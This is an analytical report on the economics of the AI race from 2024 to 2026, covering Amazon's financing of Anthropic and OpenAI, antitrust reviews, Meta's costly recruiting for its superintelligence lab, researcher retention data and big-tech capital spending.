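Neither Amazon nor Google can outvote Anthropic's founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the directors. Strategic partners mainly hold shares that normally carry no votes. Any influence the cloud companies have comes from their contracts, including the revenue targets and milestones attached to later payments.

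Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and GeekWire described its Anthropic deal two months later as the same playbook. At the time of the OpenAI deal, however, Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, even for customers who came through Amazon. With stateless access, a model handles each request without remembering earlier ones. Microsoft's exclusive right ended in April, and by October Amazon was selling GPT-6 Astra alongside Claude through Bedrock.

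### One dollar's journey

Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) reported in its headline that Anthropic would use the money from the April deal to buy Amazon chips. This is often called circular financing, and the accounting makes each step look better than it otherwise might.

When Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic, it exchanges cash for shares of equal value, so its profit does not change. Its free cash flow does not change either, because that measure subtracts spending on property and equipment but not on shares.

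Anthropic then pays the dollar to AWS for computing, and Amazon records it as revenue as it supplies the service. In the third quarter of 2026 AWS kept about 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, though it may keep less on AI, which needs expensive new chips. The payment also counts as cash from operations, so it increases Amazon's free cash flow, which was not reduced when Amazon invested the dollar.

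When other investors later buy Anthropic shares at a higher price, Amazon records a profit on the shares it already owns. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. Amazon can collect this money only by selling shares.

The same rise in value can make the lab's finances look worse. As capefearadvisors wrote in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, "The investor’s gain is the issuer’s charge." Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar promises to investors. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

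Anthropic's customers have paid for most of its computing so far, so AWS has not mostly been paying itself. If it had been, circular financing would be a serious problem. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion. So its total spending has exceeded its income from customers by only about $10 billion. In its early years, though, Anthropic depended much more on investors.

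The promises for the next decade are far larger. If Amazon invests everything it has offered, its money will cover at most 30 per cent of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS and 36 per cent of what OpenAI has. Customers or other investors must provide the rest. Broadcom's arrangement looks riskier because it is financing Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes. The notes' 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so a dollar owed today becomes about $1.54 in five years.

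Amazon's accounts separate these effects. Its operating income rose 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but net income fell slightly because net income in the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Investors can exclude such revaluations by looking only at operating income, but they cannot tell from it how much of AWS's revenue came from labs that Amazon helped to fund.

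### Amazon's own AGI group

Amazon also hedges by building its own models. Rohit Prasad, who had been head scientist for Alexa, took charge of an AGI group in 2023. The following year Amazon hired David Luan and other founders of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, and licensed its technology. Luan then led a new AGI lab in San Francisco, whose first product, Nova Act, was an agent that could operate a web browser.

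Amazon launched its Nova family of models in December 2024 and emphasised price, saying they cost at least 75 per cent less than the best models in the same class on Bedrock. A cheap model is useful to a cloud company even if it is not the most capable, since many routine jobs do not need a frontier model. It also gives Amazon an alternative to offer customers if a lab raises its prices.

The new version of Alexa shows how Amazon hedges by funding Anthropic while building its own models. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Alexa would rely mainly on Anthropic's Claude because Amazon's own software had struggled to answer quickly. The product Amazon announced six months later used both Claude and Amazon's Nova models. Without the Anthropic partnership, Amazon might have had to delay Alexa further or buy from a company with less reason to help.

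In December 2025 Jassy combined the AGI group with Amazon's chip designers and quantum-computing researchers under Peter DeSantis, a longtime cloud executive, and Prasad left. The new structure suggests that Amazon wants its own models partly to help design better chips. Two months later Amazon arranged for OpenAI to develop customised models for its products. The deal makes sense if Amazon does not expect Nova to win the race and wants a fallback.

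### Insurance, or a way to keep labs dependent

On the more favourable reading, these stakes are insurance. Amazon cannot know whether OpenAI, Anthropic or its own researchers will build the best model, so it funds all three and sells them computing. The stakes are fairly cheap compared with the roughly $220 billion that Amazon expected to spend on data centres, chips and other assets in 2026. They protect Amazon against backing the wrong lab, but not against AI as a whole earning much less than expected, in which case the shares, cloud contracts and data centres would all lose value.

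The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry's power, argued in 2025 that cloud companies had arranged the market so that "the house always wins". Labs need more computing than they can build, so they get it from a few cloud companies, which earn money from each query whether or not the lab makes a profit. The cloud companies also control many of the routes to customers. AI Now thought exclusive deals were giving way to mutual dependence, in which the cloud company could still earn money when a lab's models were used.

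Its claim that AI had little market demand has dated badly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Its prediction about who would profit has held up better. AWS grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic got 48 per cent of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces in the first half of the year, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the three companies involved, all of which sell competing models.

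Anthropic is still less dependent than a lab with a single supplier. It uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and in April 2026 it described Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. It also has enough cash to pay for some of its own equipment. The cloud companies depend on the labs too. AWS had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders in October 2026, and the full value of its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI is $248 billion. If nearly all of that $248 billion is still unfulfilled, the two labs account for around 40 per cent of the backlog.

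Smaller cloud companies can rent out chips, but few can also offer a lab tens of billions of dollars and access to thousands of corporate customers. The evidence for entrenchment is therefore stronger in the cloud market than among the labs.

### What the competition authorities found

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They had used the agency's legal powers to obtain confidential documents. The contracts gave the cloud companies varying rights to share in the labs' revenue, to be consulted, and to limit some of the labs' decisions. They also required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

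The staff worried that the deals could reduce other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and give cloud companies technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The last concern is awkward for Anthropic because its suppliers also train their own models and can learn a good deal about what Anthropic needs to train one. The report described risks and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

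Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether the investments counted as mergers. In September 2024 it decided it could not investigate Amazon's deal, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of the relevant markets was too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Neither decision established that the partnerships were good for competition.

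The first decision would be harder to repeat, because if just 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue now comes from Britain, its turnover there is well over £200 million a year. The second may be more durable, since Google's shares in Anthropic still carry no ordinary voting rights.

After a court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future deals.

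### Does shared ownership slow the race?

An investor with shares in two competitors earns less when one takes business from the other, so shared ownership could in principle reduce competition. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop showed in 2000 that the effect depends on who has control. A company with non-voting shares in a rival may compete less aggressively against it, but cannot make the rival do the same.

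If Gemini takes a dollar of profit from Claude, Google gains the dollar but loses about 14 cents through its stake in Anthropic. That loss is a small deterrent, and Google would also lose some cloud revenue, but it still has good reason to improve Gemini. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has no such deterrent. The deterrent may be stronger for Amazon, whose stake in Anthropic is probably worth far more than Amazon's own models. This could help explain why Amazon has not pushed harder to make Nova a frontier rival.

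The money has done more to bring competitors into the race. In 2023, Amazon and Google promised Anthropic up to $6 billion between them, when few other investors could offer both cash and computing on that scale. Without that support, OpenAI and Google might have faced one fewer serious competitor. By May 2026, Anthropic could raise $65 billion in a single round, with only $5 billion coming from Amazon. The cloud companies now matter more as suppliers than as investors.

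Their contracts also give the labs a reason to hurry. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. If its revenue stopped growing, the spending due in the next 12 months would use up all of it. Delaying a model that customers want would be expensive for a lab in this position.

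### If a lab cannot pay

Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the public sale, which raised about $80 billion more. The danger comes later, because its revenue could fall while most of its commitments stay fixed. Tully counted $630 billion of computing contracts and equipment leases and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Other commitments are easier to end. Its agreement to use Colossus, SpaceX's data centre, is worth up to $45 billion, but inter.capital reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

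Even if a lab cannot cancel its contract, the cloud company can collect only what the lab is able to pay. If Anthropic fell behind on its bills, Amazon could insist on full payment, but that might bankrupt a company in which it owned a large stake. Amazon would probably do better to accept later payments or more shares. Suppliers without a stake would have less reason to wait.

The effect on Amazon would depend on why the lab had failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more computing power, and Amazon could rent it the same data centres. Amazon would lose on its investment in Anthropic but might gain on its investment in OpenAI. The switch would be slower with Trainium chips than with Nvidia's, because OpenAI would have to adapt more of its software, although its deal with AWS already includes Trainium.

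If both labs failed because customers would not pay enough for AI, nobody else would be waiting to use the machines. Telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent faced this problem around 2000. They had lent customers money to buy equipment, and when those customers went bankrupt, they lost both the loans and the future sales. Amazon is much stronger than Lucent was, with $168.3 billion of cash from operations in the year to September 2026. But it spent so much on data centres and other assets that its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, and it assumes in its plans for 2027 that the labs will keep buying.

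## Meta: the goal as a way to recruit researchers

Unlike Amazon, which can back several labs and rent computers to all of them, Meta had no cloud business and no stake in a leading lab when it joined the race, so it needed researchers of its own. Mark Zuckerberg announced the goal of general intelligence in an Instagram video in January 2024, and he was unusually open that recruitment was one of his reasons. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) reports that he told The Verge that many of the best researchers "want to work on the more ambitious problems". The Jakarta Post (2024) saw recruitment as the main purpose of the new goal, though Zuckerberg also argued that Meta could not build the products it wanted without general intelligence.

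This was a sharp change for Meta. Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble", and its product teams mostly wanted AI for narrow jobs such as tagging photos and removing fake accounts. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, still had doubts. Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* quotes him at Davos, around the time of the announcement, hoping to get something "as smart as a cat" by the end of his career. Zuckerberg was vague about what general intelligence meant, which matters much less in a job offer than in a contract like Microsoft's, where it would have been a serious problem.

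Zuckerberg was much more precise about chips. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and computing power equal to 600,000 of them including its other chips. Kahn thought Zuckerberg was aiming these numbers at researchers, because the processors were scarce and Google and Microsoft had to share theirs with cloud customers. Researchers who doubted Meta's sincerity about AGI could still see that it was buying the equipment.

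### What a mission is worth in pay

Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year improving Meta's advertising, and would value working on AGI as much as another $200,000 a year. A lab trying to build AGI can hire her for a little over $800,000. Economists call the $200,000 a compensating differential. The lab saves this money only while other employers can't offer her AGI work. If several labs can, they will bid her pay up to nearly what her work is worth to them, and a company without the goal will have to beat their offers by $200,000.

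OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had the goal in January 2024. Meta was therefore probably removing a handicap rather than gaining a discount.

A shared mission can save money in another way. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak argued in 2005 that organisations need weaker financial incentives when their staff already care about the result.

It is hard to measure how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, because the best ones tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. For example, an ordinary biologist might choose between $80,000 at a company that forbids publishing and $60,000 at one that allows it, while the same companies offer a star $140,000 and $105,000. Each would give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. But someone who compared the star's $105,000 job with the ordinary biologist's $80,000 job would conclude that freedom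 to publish raises pay.

The economist Scott Stern found a way around this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He collected data on postdoctoral biologists who had received more than one job offer, and compared each person's offers. Jobs with more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish, paid less. This was still true when he left out university jobs, but the result depended on comparing offers made to the same person. In the 1999 working-paper version, the discount was about 25 per cent.

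Only part of this carries over to AI. Stern's biologists gave up pay for the freedom to publish and choose their own research, and a company can adopt AGI as its goal while restricting both. The biologists were also early in their careers and earned fairly ordinary salaries. A quarter of an $80,000 salary is $20,000, but a quarter of a $20 million package is $5 million, and there is no reason to assume people will give up the same percentage of both.

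### From Llama 4 to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta kept losing researchers after Zuckerberg announced the new goal. In May 2025, Business Insider found that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the paper on Llama, Meta's first widely used language model, had left the company, some of them before the announcement.

A month earlier Meta had released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. It had also submitted a version tuned for conversation to a popular leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. That version came second, while the one developers could download ranked far lower. Meta then postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little.

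Zuckerberg responded by looking outside the company. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI labs, and Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* reports that Wang became chief AI officer and that Nat Friedman, a former head of the programming site GitHub, would lead the work on products with him. Scale's business alone does not easily explain the price, because Google and OpenAI, both customers, moved to end their work with Scale soon after the deal, as Meta could have predicted.

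On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He put all of Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with the aim of "personal superintelligence for everyone". The organisation was named after a goal he had introduced eighteen months earlier, partly to attract researchers. The memo also listed 11 other new hires.

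### The pay offers

Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, gave the best-known figure. He said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he seemed to be at least partly wrong about the refusals, since Bloomberg reported the same month that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers.

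The amount is also doubtful. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few people in very senior roles had received offers that large, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied that he and two colleagues had each received $100 million for signing. Altman had some reason to exaggerate, because a huge figure made anyone who left look greedy, though the researchers who stayed could also learn from it how much they might be worth.

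The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta after turning down half that amount. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, depending on bonuses and Meta's share price. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous".

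Meta has confirmed much less. It disclosed the purchase of the Scale stake and told investors in July 2025 that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure. According to VectorShift, a financial-data site, this was because Meta would be paying the AI staff it hired in 2025 for a full year. Meta gave no total, so outsiders can't work out what a typical researcher received.

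Even the larger reported pay packages are small next to Meta's spending on equipment. Deitke's reported package comes to about $62 million a year, while Meta plans to spend more than $130 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If one researcher made that equipment 1 per cent more productive, the improvement would be worth $1.3 billion, about twenty times Deitke's annual pay. Fifty such packages would cost about $3 billion a year, or 2.4 per cent of the infrastructure budget. The more a company spends on chips, the more it can justify paying people who use them well, though it is hard to know in advance who those people are.

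Some people still refused Meta's offers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejected Meta's attempt to buy his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, according to a CNBC report cited in ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*. Meta instead hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines and that none had accepted yet.

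By late August 2025 two recruits had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, according to Wired, and a third had resigned. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some in LeCun's old research group, FAIR. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach to AI. So the reorganisation attracted people who wanted to build superintelligence quickly, but it also pushed out some who preferred open-ended research.

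Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta in October 2025, but stayed for less than a year. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off his departure until the company launched its Muse models and assistant in September 2026. It was not clear why he left. Meta was still hiring, and two weeks earlier it had recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in early 2026. Fried called Metz the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs.

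### Hiring a team without buying the company

In the US, a large company can usually hire a start-up's employees without paying the start-up anything. But if the founders leave this way, their investors are left with an empty company and a reason to sue. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer solves this problem by also paying the start-up for its technology, which gives the investors some of their money back. The buyer gets the people within days, does not take over the products or debts, and may avoid the review that competition authorities would give a full purchase.

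Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the clearest example. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, roughly $620 million for a licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's better models, so it probably valued the technology at far less than $620 million. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger because the team and its know-how had moved to Microsoft, but then cleared it. Companies therefore cannot rely on such deals to avoid merger review everywhere.

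In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI and bring back its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, whose earlier chatbot Google had refused to release. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini but moved to OpenAI in June 2026, after only 22 months. The money was not necessarily wasted, because Google had also hired other Character.AI staff and Gemini improved greatly while Shazeer was there.

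The Windsurf deal shows how such arrangements can also block a rival. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a popular AI programming tool, for about $3 billion. The purchase fell through in July 2025, reportedly in part because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get access to Windsurf's technology under the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Google immediately hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and paid $2.4 billion for a licence to its technology. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees were not part of the deal. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later and promised that all the remaining staff would share in the proceeds.

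Meta used a variation on this with Scale. ETCentric describes the 49 per cent stake as a way to absorb people and companies without taking a controlling interest, which might attract government scrutiny. Meta also reportedly arranged to buy part of Friedman and Gross's venture-capital fund so that both men could join. These deals may make founders more willing to start AI companies, since a large firm might pay billions for them even if the product fails. The deals are less attractive to ordinary employees, who may own shares in a company that has just lost its best people.

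### How rivals kept their staff

Companies were paying to keep researchers long before Meta's campaign. Kahn reported in January 2024 that Google was giving some of its best people seven-figure stock grants to stop them from moving to OpenAI.

Meta's offers to a few researchers raised the cost of employing people across the industry. OpenAI told staff in the summer of 2025 that it was "recalibrating" pay, according to a headline in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The Verge reported that in August OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, the largest worth millions of dollars. Meta had hired perhaps a dozen people from OpenAI by then, so OpenAI was paying many employees who might never have received an outside offer.

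Fortune (2025) reported that labs were also using strict non-compete terms, which bar people from joining a rival for some time after they leave. These terms are almost unenforceable in California, where most of the leading American labs are based. Britain allows them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using them for some senior staff in London, who were kept from joining rivals for up to a year but still received their salaries. The field moves so quickly that a researcher who waits a year may find that other people have already done the work.

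Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he said that raising pay only for the people Meta had approached would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and that employees were staying anyway. Anthropic's staff also owned shares, so their decision to stay is not clear evidence that a mission can replace pay. The company was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, about 24 times as much. Later share issues diluted the employees' stakes, but anyone who stayed still did extremely well. They could not have been certain of this in 2025, so belief in the company probably mattered, though that includes belief that its shares would rise.

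### Where researchers went

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies up to August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Older figures on retention come from the venture-capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to count how many new employees were still at the company two years later.

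| | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 64% (whole company) |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The first column is easy to misread as a measure of loyalty, because a fast-growing lab will have many hires for each departure even if people leave at a normal rate. Combining the first two columns gives a rough correction. If both labs grew in 2025 at their average rate, about 4 per cent of Anthropic's researchers and engineers left that year, compared with about 14 per cent of OpenAI's. By this estimate, OpenAI's departure rate was about 3.5 times Anthropic's, which is a large gap but smaller than the hires per departure might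 suggest.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2 per cent of staff at six leading labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies, but it gave no new retention figures for individual labs.

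DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026, but it was still hiring more people than it lost. Zeki reported a net loss in language models and related systems, because 19.2 per cent of the people who left in the previous year specialised in them, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But these are percentages of two different groups, so they do not by themselves show that more specialists left than joined. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 1.6 language-model specialists for each one it lost.

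Zeki's founder pointed out that DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing. Stern's study would predict this, since taking away scientists' freedom to publish is like cutting their pay. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". But OpenAI and Anthropic were offering shares ahead of their stock-market listings in the same period, so the figures can't show how much each factor contributed to the losses.

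The evidence for Meta is mixed. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025, the best ratio among the large technology companies. However, SignalFire's 64 per cent covers all of Meta, because LinkedIn does not list its AI group separately, and it describes people who joined before the superintelligence lab existed. There is no public figure for how many of the 2025 recruits have stayed.

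### Researchers who leave over safety

A company that recruits people by promising AGI will mostly attract people who think AGI is possible. Some of them also think it could be catastrophic, and they are likely to care a lot about how their employer behaves. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so his concern about safety helped another lab recruit him.

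Several departures in 2026 were harder for any lab to benefit from. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, over the risk of human extinction, drew much more attention. Anthropic had the best retention figures of the labs and the strongest reputation for caution. If the two researchers had joined because of its mission, that mission was also a reason for them to leave.

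Public resignations are rare, and Zeki's figures end before September, so it is too early to know whether the resignations have made recruitment harder. Researchers who stay can have more influence than those who leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers challenging the leadership of their own companies. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), which covers the same story, explains that any deal the labs make with the US government or with each other may also need the support of their top scientists. Researchers have this power, and their high pay, because the companies cannot easily replace them.

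Meta has had fewer public resignations of this kind. Perhaps it attracted people who worry less about superintelligence, or perhaps large pay packages spread over several years make it costly to leave. It did dismiss one group of safety specialists. In late June 2026 it hired Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and other staff from Virtue AI, the AI safety start-up they had founded, and it let them go about three months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety work would continue, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). A clash of styles is possible, but three months was hardly long enough to judge what the team could do.

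### What Meta got for its money

Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models, on 12 October 2026, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

The comparison leaves out Muse Wonder Full, which may be closer to Claude, and uses Claude's score at its maximum-effort setting. Cost also matters, because Meta has to serve a very large number of people who pay nothing. Its cheaper model, Muse Ember, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task and could be the better product for many everyday requests. A general index also doesn't measure how well a personal agent handles email, so Meta's claim about agent tasks could be correct even though its model is well behind on the wider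 range of tests. But a company that set out to lead in superintelligence cannot be satisfied with a 21-point gap on the best independent comparison available.

Hiring is also a poor guide to how good a lab's next model will be. In August 2026 DeepMind looked like the clearest loser in Zeki's figures, yet its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders within months. Meta had spent more than a year recruiting from its rivals and was still catching up. Models take a long time to build and depend on chips, data and accumulated code as well as famous researchers, so the full effect of Meta's hiring may not be visible yet. Without the new staff, Meta might have fallen further behind after Llama 4.

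The contribution of the goal itself is even harder to determine. Meta adopted AGI as its goal in January 2024, but the big wave of recruits came in mid-2025, when Zuckerberg added extraordinary pay, a new lab and personal phone calls. He would not have needed to offer so much money if the mission had been enough. The goal was probably still necessary, since these researchers already had well-paid jobs at labs that were trying to build AGI, and few would have moved to a company that called it technobabble.

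The cost is easier to see in Meta's accounts, though pay is only a small part of it. Free cash flow was $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift. A year later it had fallen to $784 million, as Meta (2026) reported, mainly because of spending on data centres and chips. In May 2026 the company also cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

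## Capital spending from 2024 to 2026

Most of the money in the race goes on capital spending, which buys long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion this way in 2023 and expect to spend almost five times as much in 2026. Their executives admit they may be building too much but think building too little would be worse.

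### What the four companies spent

| $ billion, calendar years | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (October guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 150 | about 245 | about 410 | 720–740 |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' own results, and the guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its row shows the sum of the quarters in each calendar year. The companies also count spending slightly differently. Microsoft includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which work like buying in instalments, while Amazon counts only cash purchases.

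Total spending grew by about two thirds in 2024 and again in 2025, and the guidance for 2026 implies growth of 76 to 80 per cent. In January the companies expected to spend a little over $640 billion, and by July they had raised that to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The top of the range came down slightly in October because Microsoft's outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

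Amazon's guidance of about $220 billion for the year looks low. Amazon spent $175.7 billion in the first nine months, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData cited in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026). That leaves about $44 billion for the last quarter, but Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third, according to 鲍. Unless spending falls sharply, the year's total will be well above the guidance. Not all of the money is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the plan also covers robots and satellites.

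Some of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more computing. Amy Hood told investors in October that Microsoft's spending reflected higher prices for memory and storage. Those prices have probably risen partly because all the large firms are buying at once, so each company's spending raises its rivals' data centre costs.

Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend more than $1 trillion combined.

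### How they pay for it

Until recently, these companies could easily pay for their data centres from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, was $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025. Fitzgerald put it at $62.4 billion a year later.

Amazon's free cash flow was the lowest, at minus $42.4 billion over the year. Meta's fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Microsoft was the exception, with positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the quarter, down 27 per cent from a year earlier.

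Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, mostly because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, largely to supply customers who buy its TPU chips. Without those two items, free cash flow would still have been about minus $0.7 billion, even though operating income rose 30 per cent in the same quarter.

Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in three months, and it bought back no stock, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Business Standard's editorial *AI capex boom* (2026) says that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from selling shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion. Microsoft still returned $10.2 billion to its shareholders in the quarter.

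Meta also keeps some construction costs out of its capital spending. It owns 20 per cent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Its share of the cost is about $8 billion, and it will pay for the rest gradually through rent.

The companies have promised far more than they have spent so far. Rijo found that Alphabet's October filing listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things like chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is more than four times its capital spending for 2026. Alphabet also listed $130.5 billion of leases that had not started and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Under these guarantees, Alphabet may have to pay if those companies' tenants do not.

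The cloud companies have customer commitments to set against this spending. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. AWS had $578 billion and Alphabet $567.7 billion, for a total of $1.82 trillion. But OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to pay the three companies about $700 billion, so up to 38 per cent of the total depends on two young companies that get some of their money from the same cloud companies.

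### The executives' argument

In July 2024 a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether the industry might have too many data centres by the following year. Fierce Network noted that Alphabet's quarterly capital spending had nearly doubled in a year, from $6.9 billion to $13.2 billion. Pichai answered that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), he reasoned that spare machines would last a long time and that Google could use them in Search, YouTube and Cloud.

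*It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying in September 2025 that it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent "a couple hundred billion dollars". He thought it would be worse to plan for superintelligence in five years and see it arrive in three, because Meta would then be out of position for the most important technology in history. He also said a collapse was "definitely a possibility", as had happened after the railway and dot-com booms. He thought Meta would survive one, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors continuing to fund them.

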